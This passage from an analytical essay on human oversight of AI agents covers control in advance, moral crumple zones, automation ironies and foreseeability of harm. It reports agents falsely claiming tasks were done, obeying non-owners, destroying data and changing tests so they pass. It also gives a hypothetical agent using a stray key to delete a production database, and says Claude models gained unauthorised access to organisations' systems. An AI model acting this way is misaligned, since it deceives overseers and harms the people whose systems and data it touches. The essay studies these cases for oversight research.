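The overseer then repeats a cycle of specifying the agenda, letting the agent run, inspecting what it did and revising the agenda. Inspection can reveal commitments she hadn't written down because she hadn't noticed them, and her priority for students may be one. It can also reveal choices that the agenda left open. If the agent rewrote the billing code when the developer would have preferred a small patch, the developer can add that preference for next time. This partly answers the worry, raised by Kozlovski's argument,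 that an agent would have to spend the whole evening asking questions. Inspection also gives other people, such as a student who could not get a meeting, a chance to object.

For the cycle to work, the system has to meet three demands:

- The overseer can express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, and the system preserves that structure instead of reducing it to a flat list of rules (articulability).
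- She can read what the agent did against the agenda, including patterns across many actions. A million machine-readable justifications would fail this demand if no person could read them (inspectability).
- Her revisions reach the agent reliably and soon enough. If each one required the supplier to retrain the model, she would keep inspecting work that the agent had done under an old agenda (modifiability).

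The modifiability requirement fixes a weakness in the tracking condition. The billing agent that nobody could reach might satisfy the tracking condition all year by responding to good reasons, but it would fail this requirement because nobody could revise it. An overseer who can modify an agent has some real power over it, even if only between runs.

Inspection still comes after the fact, like the review of patterns that Baum and colleagues consider too late. If the head discovers her priority for students only by reading a week of refusals, the agent has already turned those students away. She could first test a draft agenda in a simulation, or include a trigger that makes the agent ask her after it has refused three students in a week, but to write that trigger she would already need to have thought of the students. The cycle is well suited to small harms that recur, because next week's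 students benefit from this week's inspection. It does much less to protect last year's invoices, because the agent can destroy them by overwriting them once.

### Whose reasons go into the agenda

Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp, who worried that if good reasons are the same for everyone, showing that a system tracks them cannot show who is responsible for the system. They reply that the reasons in the agenda come from the overseer's roles. The head of the group has a duty to make time for these students because she supervises them, and a duty to keep the manuscript confidential because she belongs to an institution with a confidentiality policy. Everyone may have some reason to respect confidentiality, but this reason is in the agenda because of her position, so it counts as hers. They accept that this answer applies only when someone has such a role.

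Roles also supply much of the agenda before the overseer has written anything. She can see from them where the agenda needs a decision, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. Some of the agenda will come from her employer or funder rather than her own judgement.

The answer explains whose reasons they are, but it doesn't by itself show that she is in control, since the supplier might have trained the agent to protect unpublished work before she wrote the agenda. She is in control because the agent would behave differently if she revised it. Her role instead explains why writing the agenda is her job and why she has to answer for it.

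### When the agenda is only paper

A company could show a regulator agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions, and so appear to be in control, while running its agent exactly as before. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that their demands make an illusion of control easier to detect but do not prevent it. Their account suggests a simple check, which is whether the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does. If the developer adds a line about preserving the original totals and the agent overwrites them anyway, that line did not control what the agent did.

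They identify four possible failures. The overseer is at fault if she writes a poor agenda or fails to inspect the results. The provider is responsible if the system fails to turn the agenda into something the agent can use, or if the agent does not follow it. They cite *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents do not follow their instructions.

Shapira and colleagues ran six agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, files, a memory that lasted between conversations, and a shell. Each agent had an owner and written instructions, which the agent could edit. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to make them fail.

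The resulting paper describes eleven failures. Agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners, revealed private information and took destructive actions. In several cases they reported finishing a task when they had not. One agent, trying to protect an outsider's secret, disabled its own email program and announced that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox. False reports are a particular problem for control in advance, because an overseer who checks only the agent's reports will revise the agenda based on something that never happened.

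The agents also refused in several cases to forge an email's sender, alter stored messages or pass hidden instructions to other agents. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, which a single example can show, and did not estimate how often agents fail. They also gave the agents unrestricted shell access and set no limits on tool use. The results therefore show what can happen when an agent has written instructions and hardly any barriers, but they do not test the full arrangement that Baum and colleagues propose.

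Benchmarks give a better idea of how often written policies fail. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks, each with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked whether the agents had done what the handbook required and nothing it forbade. The best of thirty configurations met every requirement in 36.2% of its attempts, and most of the leading ones did so in fewer than 25%. Allowing one mistake per attempt roughly doubled the leaders' scores, so agents often got most of a job right. But some of their mistakes were the kind an overseer would fear, such as obeying a plausible request from someone with no authority to make it, or carrying out a required check and then acting against its result.

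Agents don't always follow even a short rule, and its wording affects how often they do. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 86 programming tasks, with one rule added to the file where developers keep standing instructions. The rule required a short comment in every function the agent added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied fully in 78.0% of sessions when the rule was a direct instruction, but in 64.2% when it began with "if". The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 complied fully in 71.6% and 35.6% of sessions respectively, and in only 17.3% when the rule was a prohibition beginning with "never". Two open-weight models stayed below 21% with every wording. The study tested one trivial rule, with one sentence in each style, so the figures may not carry over to rules about deleting data. Still, a rule about when an agent must refer back to its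 overseer is conditional by nature, and people naturally write limits on an agent's authority as prohibitions.

An agent may also break a policy because it lacks the facts needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that models broke an organisation's rules in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases of this kind. If the developer's agenda requires the agent to preserve records that are under a court order, the agent needs to know which records those are.

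*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports that agents set up to persist break more constraints when they cannot complete a task within the rules, and that the size of the effect depends on whether the user stays engaged during the run. The developer who prepares the invoice job and then goes to make tea is not engaged during the run.

An overseer could respond to this evidence by relying on barriers instead of the agent's obedience, but barriers can enforce only part of the agenda. A read-only account prevents the overwrite however the developer worded the rule, a mail server could block attachments marked confidential, and a database could require a person's approval for any deletion. But no server setting can make an agent give proper weight to a student's need for supervision. Baum and colleagues introduced the agenda mainly to convey commitments of that kind, and for these the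 overseer still depends on how well the agent responds to what she has written.

Control in advance also needs a way to interrupt the run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rejects oversight limited to a consent screen at the start. It calls for permissions that a person can withdraw halfway through a job, and for a checkpoint that can block a tool call. Baum and colleagues would agree, since they present the agenda as a complement to intervention, and a person steps in when a trigger makes the agent refer back. But a trigger covers only situations somebody foresaw, and the developer may learn of the court order from a phone call while the agent is working.

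### When to wait, and when there are several overseers

Baum and colleagues do not want to lower their demands to fit current agents, though they think the evidence suggests that present systems do not meet those demands in any substantial sense. In their view, if high-risk agents need oversight in advance and their systems cannot support it, organisations should put off using the agents until the systems can. They leave open whether using such an agent anyway would also breach Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, because the Act ties the required oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context.

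One objection is that human employees don't follow a hundred-page handbook perfectly either. This is a fair point about the invoice job, at least if the agent has a read-only account and the developer checks its code before using it. It is less persuasive for an agent that decides who gets a job interview, because a pattern of rejections could do serious harm before anyone noticed it.

The account is also limited to one person who supervises one or more agents. It does not yet cover several people who share the oversight, agents that negotiate with one another, or an overseer that is an institution, and this affects many ordinary companies. The account probably covers a developer who sets the agenda alone and whose agent delegates work to subagents. But the finance department may want the agent to correct last year's invoices, while the auditors want it to leave them alone. If each adds a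 line to the agenda, somebody has to decide before the agent starts which line takes priority, and the developer may have no authority to do so.

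## The view that human oversight often assigns blame without giving control

Sceptics about human oversight think a company that names an overseer may end up with someone to blame who has no real control. Suppose the finance department and the auditors never settle their disagreement, the agent overwrites last year's invoices, and the company writes in its incident report that the developer approved the change. The developer did approve it, but had no authority over the choice that mattered. Sceptics expect this to happen often.

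### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. In that type of Airbus, computers normally override any movement of the pilot's stick that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, which shut off both the autopilot and the protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up,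 and a stall warning sounded. The way out of a stall is to push the nose down, but he kept pulling it up.

The cockpit made the mistake hard to notice. Only one stick controls the plane at a time, and neither pilot can feel what the other is doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back and neither knew. A stall begins at an angle of about 10 degrees, but when the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

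French investigators listed several causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback they got from the aircraft, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. Elish thinks the rules encourage this focus on pilots. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This one had handed over as designed, so by those standards only the pilot could have malfunctioned.

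Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, which in this case eventually fell on the companies. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The companies had blamed pilot error, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023, but the appeals court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*. Airbus said it would appeal, as France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports. Blame can therefore move from the operator back to the organisations, but here it took seventeen years, and the maximum fine was only €225,000 for each company.

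Some failures produce no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered none. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had worked on the case for months before the public heard of it. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. A deletion by a coding agent is a good candidate, because the news can spread within hours and the log records that the developer clicked "approve".

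The person in the crumple zone may still deserve some blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. But the driver may have been streaming a television programme at the time. Elish's point still holds if the driver was careless, because it concerns how blame is divided between the operator and everyone else who shaped what the car did.

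### Green's survey of oversight policies

Elish studies what happens after an accident. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines the rules that require human overseers. It surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on algorithms that help governments make decisions, such as whom to detain before trial or which families to investigate for child neglect.

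Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can get around such a rule by having an employee sign each decision. Another fourteen emphasize that officials can overrule the algorithm. Green reports that officials often use this freedom badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Officials also accept advice they should reject. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

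The remaining seven policies require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term. They generally call for an overseer who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider other evidence. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of the three kinds of policy requires. He mentions one exception, in which staff who used a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

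Green also argues that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use COMPAS if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court was relying on judges to correct its faults, which the evidence suggests they will not do.

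In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, with the chief citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bear more responsibility than the investigators, because they chose or supplied a system that was so often wrong.

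Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses would be forbidden, and people would decide alone where a decision needs a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. Green would presume that human oversight does not work until someone proves otherwise, so an agency that planned to rely on it would have to show in experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, that people can do the overseeing and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's case, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. The agency would have to keep monitoring the oversight afterwards.

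A company could apply Green's test to a coding agent fairly easily, by mixing harmful commands into requests on a test copy of the database and counting how many its developers stop. His evidence is harder to apply to coding agents. Much of it concerns a single prediction about a person, which an official may have no quick way to check, whereas a developer can rerun the tests or add up an invoice. Green also defines human oversight as judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his findings are not evidence against limiting the agent's database account beforehand.

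### The ironies of automation

Green doubts that training can solve the problem, partly because of an argument in Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

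This arrangement undermines the skills it depends on. An expert who only monitors gets no practice and slowly becomes a beginner. But when the expert has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual. The expert also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. Software companies may face the same problem when developers who have only ever supervised agents replace those who learned to program without them.

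Bainbridge also thought that the human monitor had "an impossible task". A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, than a person can, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

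She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Alarms could alert them to rare events, and a process that is cheap and simple to shut down could shut itself down. If people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most reliable systems, which hardly ever need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

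### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and also criticize their design. Suppliers tell users to check what an agent does but give them few ways to do so. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. Plans, reasoning and tool calls appear faster than anyone can read them, in an order that suits the agent. After many requests for approval, people stop paying close attention.

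They also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on loss of skill and critical thinking among heavy AI users, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also describe experienced developers who relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct, even though an agent can change a test to make it pass.

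Training could make the problem worse. If a supplier counts approvals as a sign of success, and tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. The next overseer would then look even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" goes somewhat beyond the evidence cited for it, much of which concerns people using AI for their own work. That evidence is relevant to coding agents, because the user and the overseer are often the same person, but it does not isolate the effect of overseeing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider gap in the research, since most work on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument.

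Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. The examples here apply them to the invoice job.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The developer writes down what the fix should change before seeing the agent's plan |
| Decision design | The agent presents related edits together and asks separately about the database |
| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants a faulty command and checks whether the developer catches it |
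| Training and exercises | The developer regularly fixes a billing error without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | A colleague takes over before the developer is too tired to read |
| Role design | The person who reviews the change does not benefit from closing the ticket |

They want organisations to combine several of these. Breaks and planted errors, for example, still help when the overseer's judgement has begun to fail. Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company might avoid this by telling the developer afterwards which errors it had planted. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance. If they did, data collected to improve oversight could become evidence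 against the overseer.

### Do fail, must fail, make matters worse

People often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that overseers fail in practice, that they inevitably fail, and that naming an overseer makes matters worse.

To show that overseers fail, researchers have to count how many harmful actions they let through in real work, how many they stop, and how many harmless ones they block. A list of accidents is not enough, because newspapers rarely report the times a developer refused to let an agent delete something. Green has roughly the right kind of evidence for some government algorithms. There is much less for AI agents, although experiments on permission prompts have begun to provide it.

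The claim that overseers must fail requires a reason why no arrangement could work. Bainbridge's "impossible task" comes closest to giving one, but it concerns checking a faster computer's decisions as it makes them. Checking a result can be far easier than producing it. A developer who would need all evening to find the rounding error can add up a corrected invoice in a minute. None of these sceptics really defends the general claim. Green says that how far oversight could improve is an open empirical question, and Bainbridge and Mitchell et al. recommend remedies that would be pointless if failure were certain. It is more plausible that oversight must fail where a person can check neither the agent's steps in time nor its results before they do harm.

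Whether naming an overseer makes matters worse depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the Wisconsin court could not have pointed to the judges' discretion, it might have kept COMPAS out of sentencing, or it might have found another justification. Elish's and Green's cases show that organisations unfairly blame the overseer after a failure, but they don't show that having an overseer made the failure more likely. Researchers could test this by comparing similar agencies before and after they had to appoint overseers, to see whether they bought worse systems or dropped other safeguards.

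This claim can be true even if overseers are fairly good. A company whose developer catches nine in ten harmful commands may end up worse off if it trusts the developer to catch them all and stops keeping separate backups. A useless overseer does little damage if everybody knows they are useless and the company keeps its backups.

### Better design and organised distrust

One reply to the sceptics is that companies can fix poor oversight through better design, by giving overseers the information, time or working stop button they lack. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a similar argument about the law, saying that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Green accepts that design can help. For example, asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result. But he doubts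 that design can remove the problem entirely, and he adds that good oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. This worry is serious for police surveillance but hardly applies to correcting invoices.

The reply answers the claim that overseers must fail, but it answers the concern about blame less well. With better controls, the pilots of Flight 447 might have recovered from the stall. If they had crashed anyway, the certification rules would still have treated the pilots as the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

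Johann Laux, who with Baum distinguished gates from switches, proposes organising oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI, mainly in the public sector:

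- organisations justify their use of the system and show that its overseers are competent;
- outside auditors serve for limited periods, so that they do not come to depend on the companies they audit;
- groups make some of the decisions;
- no single oversight body has too much power;
- people affected by a decision can challenge it;
- organisations disclose how the oversight works and how well it performs.

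These principles can conflict. Replacing auditors regularly makes them harder to capture but also removes people who have learned the job. Groups can correct individual errors or amplify them. The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, and Laux points out that two people are too few to improve judgement by combining opinions. He supports Green's demand for evidence but expects it to be harder to meet for fundamental rights than for physical safety, because people disagree about what a good outcome is.

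For the invoice job, a company could have someone from finance confirm any overwrite, ask an auditor to sample the logs, and give customers an easy way to dispute a changed total. The company would then have planned for the developer's mistake. But Laux also raises the possibility of making overseers legally liable when they fail through intent or negligence. This might make them more careful, but it could also make them more of a moral crumple zone. After an accident, a tired developer's fiftieth approval is likely to look negligent. Somebody else may have decided months earlier to give the agent write access to the invoices, but that decision does not appear in that evening's log.

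## How much must an overseer foresee?

The person who gave the agent write access to the invoices was probably not at a keyboard on the evening it overwrote them. Holding that person responsible means going back to the decision to grant access and showing that it led to the damage in a way the person foresaw or could have foreseen. Philosophers call this tracing back. They disagree about how much of the later outcome a person must have been able to foresee.

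### Drunk drivers and unpleasant managers

Fischer and Tognazzini use the standard example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. Even if by then he no longer has the control that responsibility requires, he is still responsible, because he had control when he chose to drink, and he knew or should have known what drinking might lead to. Earlier control is not enough without that knowledge. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, imagines a driver who freely chose to drink iced tea that someone had secretly spiked. It would be unfair to blame that driver for a crash.

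An overseer can be in Dan's position without being drunk. At six o'clock the developer turns off the agent's permission prompts and goes out to dinner. At eight, while the developer is still out and unable to intervene, the agent deletes a database table. If the developer is responsible for the deletion, it is because they turned off the prompts and left.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many cases do not fit this pattern. Jeff is a middle manager whose company tells him to lay off a group of long-serving employees. He does it in a rude and insensitive way, because he is a jerk and has long since stopped thinking about how he treats people. He became one more or less on purpose. At fifteen he decided that boys who behaved like jerks had more success with girls, worried for a while about what his friends would think, and then trained himself to behave that way. Vargas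 expects readers to accept three claims about him:

1. Jeff is responsible for the way he laid off the employees.
2. He did not have the necessary control over his behaviour when he did it.
3. At no earlier time when he had control could he reasonably have foreseen it.

These claims cannot all be true if people are responsible for a later act only when they had both control and foresight at some suitable time. Vargas concludes that philosophers must stop tracing responsibility back to earlier acts, rethink the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

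Fischer and Tognazzini doubt the second claim, since most jerks can restrain themselves, but their main reply concerns the third. They point out that one can describe what Jeff did more or less broadly:

- Jeff lays off these employees, on this day, in exactly this manner.
- Jeff lays off some employees or other, at some point in his life, in a despicable manner because of his jerky character.
- Jeff treats some people badly at some point because of his jerky character.

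At fifteen, Jeff could not have foreseen the layoffs, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough to make him responsible. Similarly, people who get drunk can be responsible for what they do that night without having known the details in advance. Fischer and Tognazzini also don't think it matters if Jeff believed he was becoming "cool", because he should still have expected to hurt people.

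Fischer and Tognazzini's treatment of two of Vargas's other cases bears on overseers. Ruben comes home excited from a football game, after a few beers, throws his small niece into the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. He could have foreseen that he might drop her, though not that he would this time. Paulina, on her first visit to Florida, freezes in fear when an alligator goes for her son. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible for failing to save him, but if she is, they would trace her responsibility to not having found out about the local wildlife before she went. A developer who has never read what the supplier says about an agent's known faults is in a similar position, though with a better chance of finding the information.

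### Responsibility that builds up slowly

Shabo grants that this reply may work for Jeff, because Jeff made an identifiable decision. He therefore describes Greg, who copies the sneers and snide remarks of the popular children at his new school without ever deciding to. Greg outgrows the manner after college, but it leaves him unable to take seriously the interests of people he considers beneath him. Years later, hoping for a slightly larger bonus, he writes a report that eliminates far more jobs than his superiors had expected.

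Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and argues that the risk of this kind of harm should not have been obvious to him at any of them. Greg could perhaps have foreseen becoming an unpleasant colleague, but not becoming someone who would casually ruin people's lives. He still seems blameworthy. He kept ignoring reasons to treat others better, and each time he did, he became less likely to notice the next one.

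One could answer that "an unpleasant colleague" is broad enough to cover the actual harm. Shabo thinks the harm goes well beyond that description, so the disagreement is again about how broadly to describe what happened.

He suggests a compromise, but only in outline. Foresight is necessary when responsibility depends on a pivotal moment, a point where an act carries a recognisable risk of removing any later reasonable chance to avoid the outcome. Drinking with no plan for getting home is an example. When someone's character forms gradually, they may be responsible for the result even though they could not have foreseen it at any particular time.

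A developer can change gradually too. In January they read every request from the agent. By June, after hundreds of harmless ones, they approve requests by reflex. There may have been no single moment when they should have seen the danger. Shabo's compromise would still allow others to blame them if they had ignored warning signs along the way, such as a harmful command they nearly approved in March. But pivotal moments are easier to find in software than in someone's character. Somebody turned off the prompts, added a command to the permitted list or gave the agent a password, usually at a recorded time. Even Shabo would require foresight for decisions like these.

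### Four standards of foresight

Requiring foresight leaves two questions open. One is whether the overseer must actually have foreseen the outcome, or whether it is enough that a reasonable person in their position would have. The other is whether the foresight must be of the particular outcome or only of its type. Combining the answers gives four possible standards.

Suppose the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, so that it cannot overwrite any invoices, and leaves it running overnight. The tests fail because the disk is full. While looking for space, the agent finds an access key for the company's cloud provider in an old script. It uses the key to list the company's storage volumes, mistakes one with a meaningless name for a leftover, and deletes it. That volume held the production database, and nobody at the company had imagined that a full disk could lead to its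 deletion.

| | The particular outcome | The type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Actual foresight | Did the developer foresee that the agent would find the key and delete this volume? No. | Did the developer think that the agent might destroy live data? Yes, which is why they chose a read-only account. |
| Reasonable foreseeability | Would a careful developer have foreseen it? Probably not. | Would a careful developer have thought that the agent might destroy live data? Yes. |

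An overseer who meets one of these standards cannot use ignorance as an excuse, but they are not necessarily at fault. This developer foresaw the type of harm and took a sensible precaution against it, so they may deserve little blame.

Suppose a careless colleague runs the same agent with full access and has never wondered what it might delete. The colleague did not foresee even the type of harm, so if actual foresight were required, they would have a better excuse than the developer who worried about it. This is a good reason to prefer reasonable foreseeability, at least for someone whose job is to think about such things.

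Choosing between the particular outcome and its type is harder because many descriptions lie between them. "The agent deletes the production database overnight" leaves out the disk, the key and the volume, so it is much easier to foresee than the full story. The description can be made more general until it is only "something goes wrong", which anyone can foresee about anything. If that were enough, every harm would be foreseeable and the requirement would excuse nobody.

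Fischer and Tognazzini's broadest description of Jeff's behaviour is that he treats people badly as a result of his jerky character. This suggests one limit, which is that the harm has to come from whatever made the earlier choice risky. If the overnight run made the developer's laptop overheat and set fire to a sofa, "Leaving the agent running causes damage" would cover the fire as well as the lost database. But the risk the developer took by giving an agent a shell was that it might run a harmful command, which is not what caused the fire.

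A second limit is that a description should count only if it is specific enough to suggest a precaution that would have helped. "Something may go wrong" applies equally to every job, so it gives no reason to take any particular precaution. "An agent with a shell may use any key it finds to destroy live data" would have led a careful developer to search the machine for keys and keep a backup beyond the agent's reach, which would have prevented the loss or made it reparable.

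This limit won't settle every case, because people can disagree about which precautions were worth the effort. But it fits control in advance, where an overseer has to foresee enough to set the right restrictions on an agent but doesn't need to foresee every command the agent will run within them.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

American courts have long faced the same problem, because a negligence claim normally fails if the harm was unforeseeable. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Cecil Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, examines how courts should handle cases in which AI agents injure people. Abungu expects the injured person to describe the risk in general terms and the company that made the agent to describe the exact chain of events. For example, if a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list and the patient dies,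 the family will say that a scheduling error could obviously kill someone, while the company will say that nobody could have predicted this particular error.

Courts consider foreseeability at three stages, and the appropriate breadth differs between them.

At the duty stage, a judge decides whether the defendant had any obligation to take care. Courts in a few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding this. Courts in most states still do, and most of those look closely at the particular injury or risk.

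At the breach stage, a jury decides whether the defendant took enough care, given how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was. The exact injury usually does not have to be foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. The jury must also judge by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

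At the proximate cause stage, the jury decides whether the injury is close enough to the risk the defendant created. One court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail here because the harm happened in an unexpected way, but courts have allowed claims over some very strange accidents. In one case, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi ran into a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander as people removed the taxi. Both courts held that the harm was foreseeable. By comparison, a full disk that leads to a deleted database does not seem especially strange.

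Abungu wants courts, at the duty stage, to treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may physically injure someone through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the details when they consider breach and proximate cause, so that liability would not become unlimited. This is a practical way to deal with the problem of stretching. The description is so broad that it excludes hardly any injury, but it only lets the claim proceed, and the injured person still has to prove breach and proximate cause.

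He favours injured people because he thinks an agent's unpredictability results from its developers' choices. They could have built something easier to interpret and predict, but they often preferred better performance. If he is right, Matthias's premise that nobody can predict a learning machine does not excuse the people who decided to build one. The argument applies less strongly to an overseer, who did not design the agent but may have decided how much it could do without asking.

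Abungu limits his proposal to personal injury, partly because the law has long treated injuries to people as more serious than financial losses. His proposal therefore does not cover the deleted database. Negligence law is also mainly about who should pay, and a person can owe compensation for an accident they could no longer control when it happened.

### Owing an account

A person may owe others an account even of a harm they could not have foreseen. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who hits and kills a child despite driving carefully. Most people would be appalled if the driver called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened, and that they have a right to demand one.

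He calls this strict moral answerability, an idea he also develops in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were careful and did not foresee it. Every driver has an obligation to guard against collisions, so the lorry driver is answerable for this one however carefully he drove.

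Kiener starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The lorry driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing he can do is explain himself and assure the parents that he takes the death seriously. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes rather than as a proof. David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was not at fault.

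Strict answerability is milder than strict liability, under which a court can make someone pay no matter how careful they were. The lorry driver can avoid blame by showing that he took proper care, but he still has to give the explanation.

Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply the idea to overseers of AI agents, with more emphasis on the overseer's earlier opportunity to take precautions. If the secretary agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, they would ask whether the instructions from the head of the research group protected what her position required her to protect, and whether she checked the agent's work often enough. They would not ask whether she foresaw that message. In the case of the deleted database, the developer would have to say why they left the agent running overnight, whether they looked for stray keys, and what they had arranged about backups.

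Owing such an account requires much less than having been in control. Kiener says the driver's answer can be brief and can include the words "that failure was beyond my control". If that answer can be true and sufficient, then owing an answer does not show that someone had control.

Several people can also owe an explanation for a harm that none of them controlled. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable, though how strongly each is obliged to answer may depend on how much they contributed. Similarly,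 the developer, the agent's supplier and whoever left the key in the old script would all owe an explanation for the deleted database. A company can therefore name an overseer who owes its customers an explanation and still be wrong to tell them that the overseer was in control.

### Claude models on real systems

These standards can be applied to real events that Anthropic reported in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A longer assessment, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident, from January.

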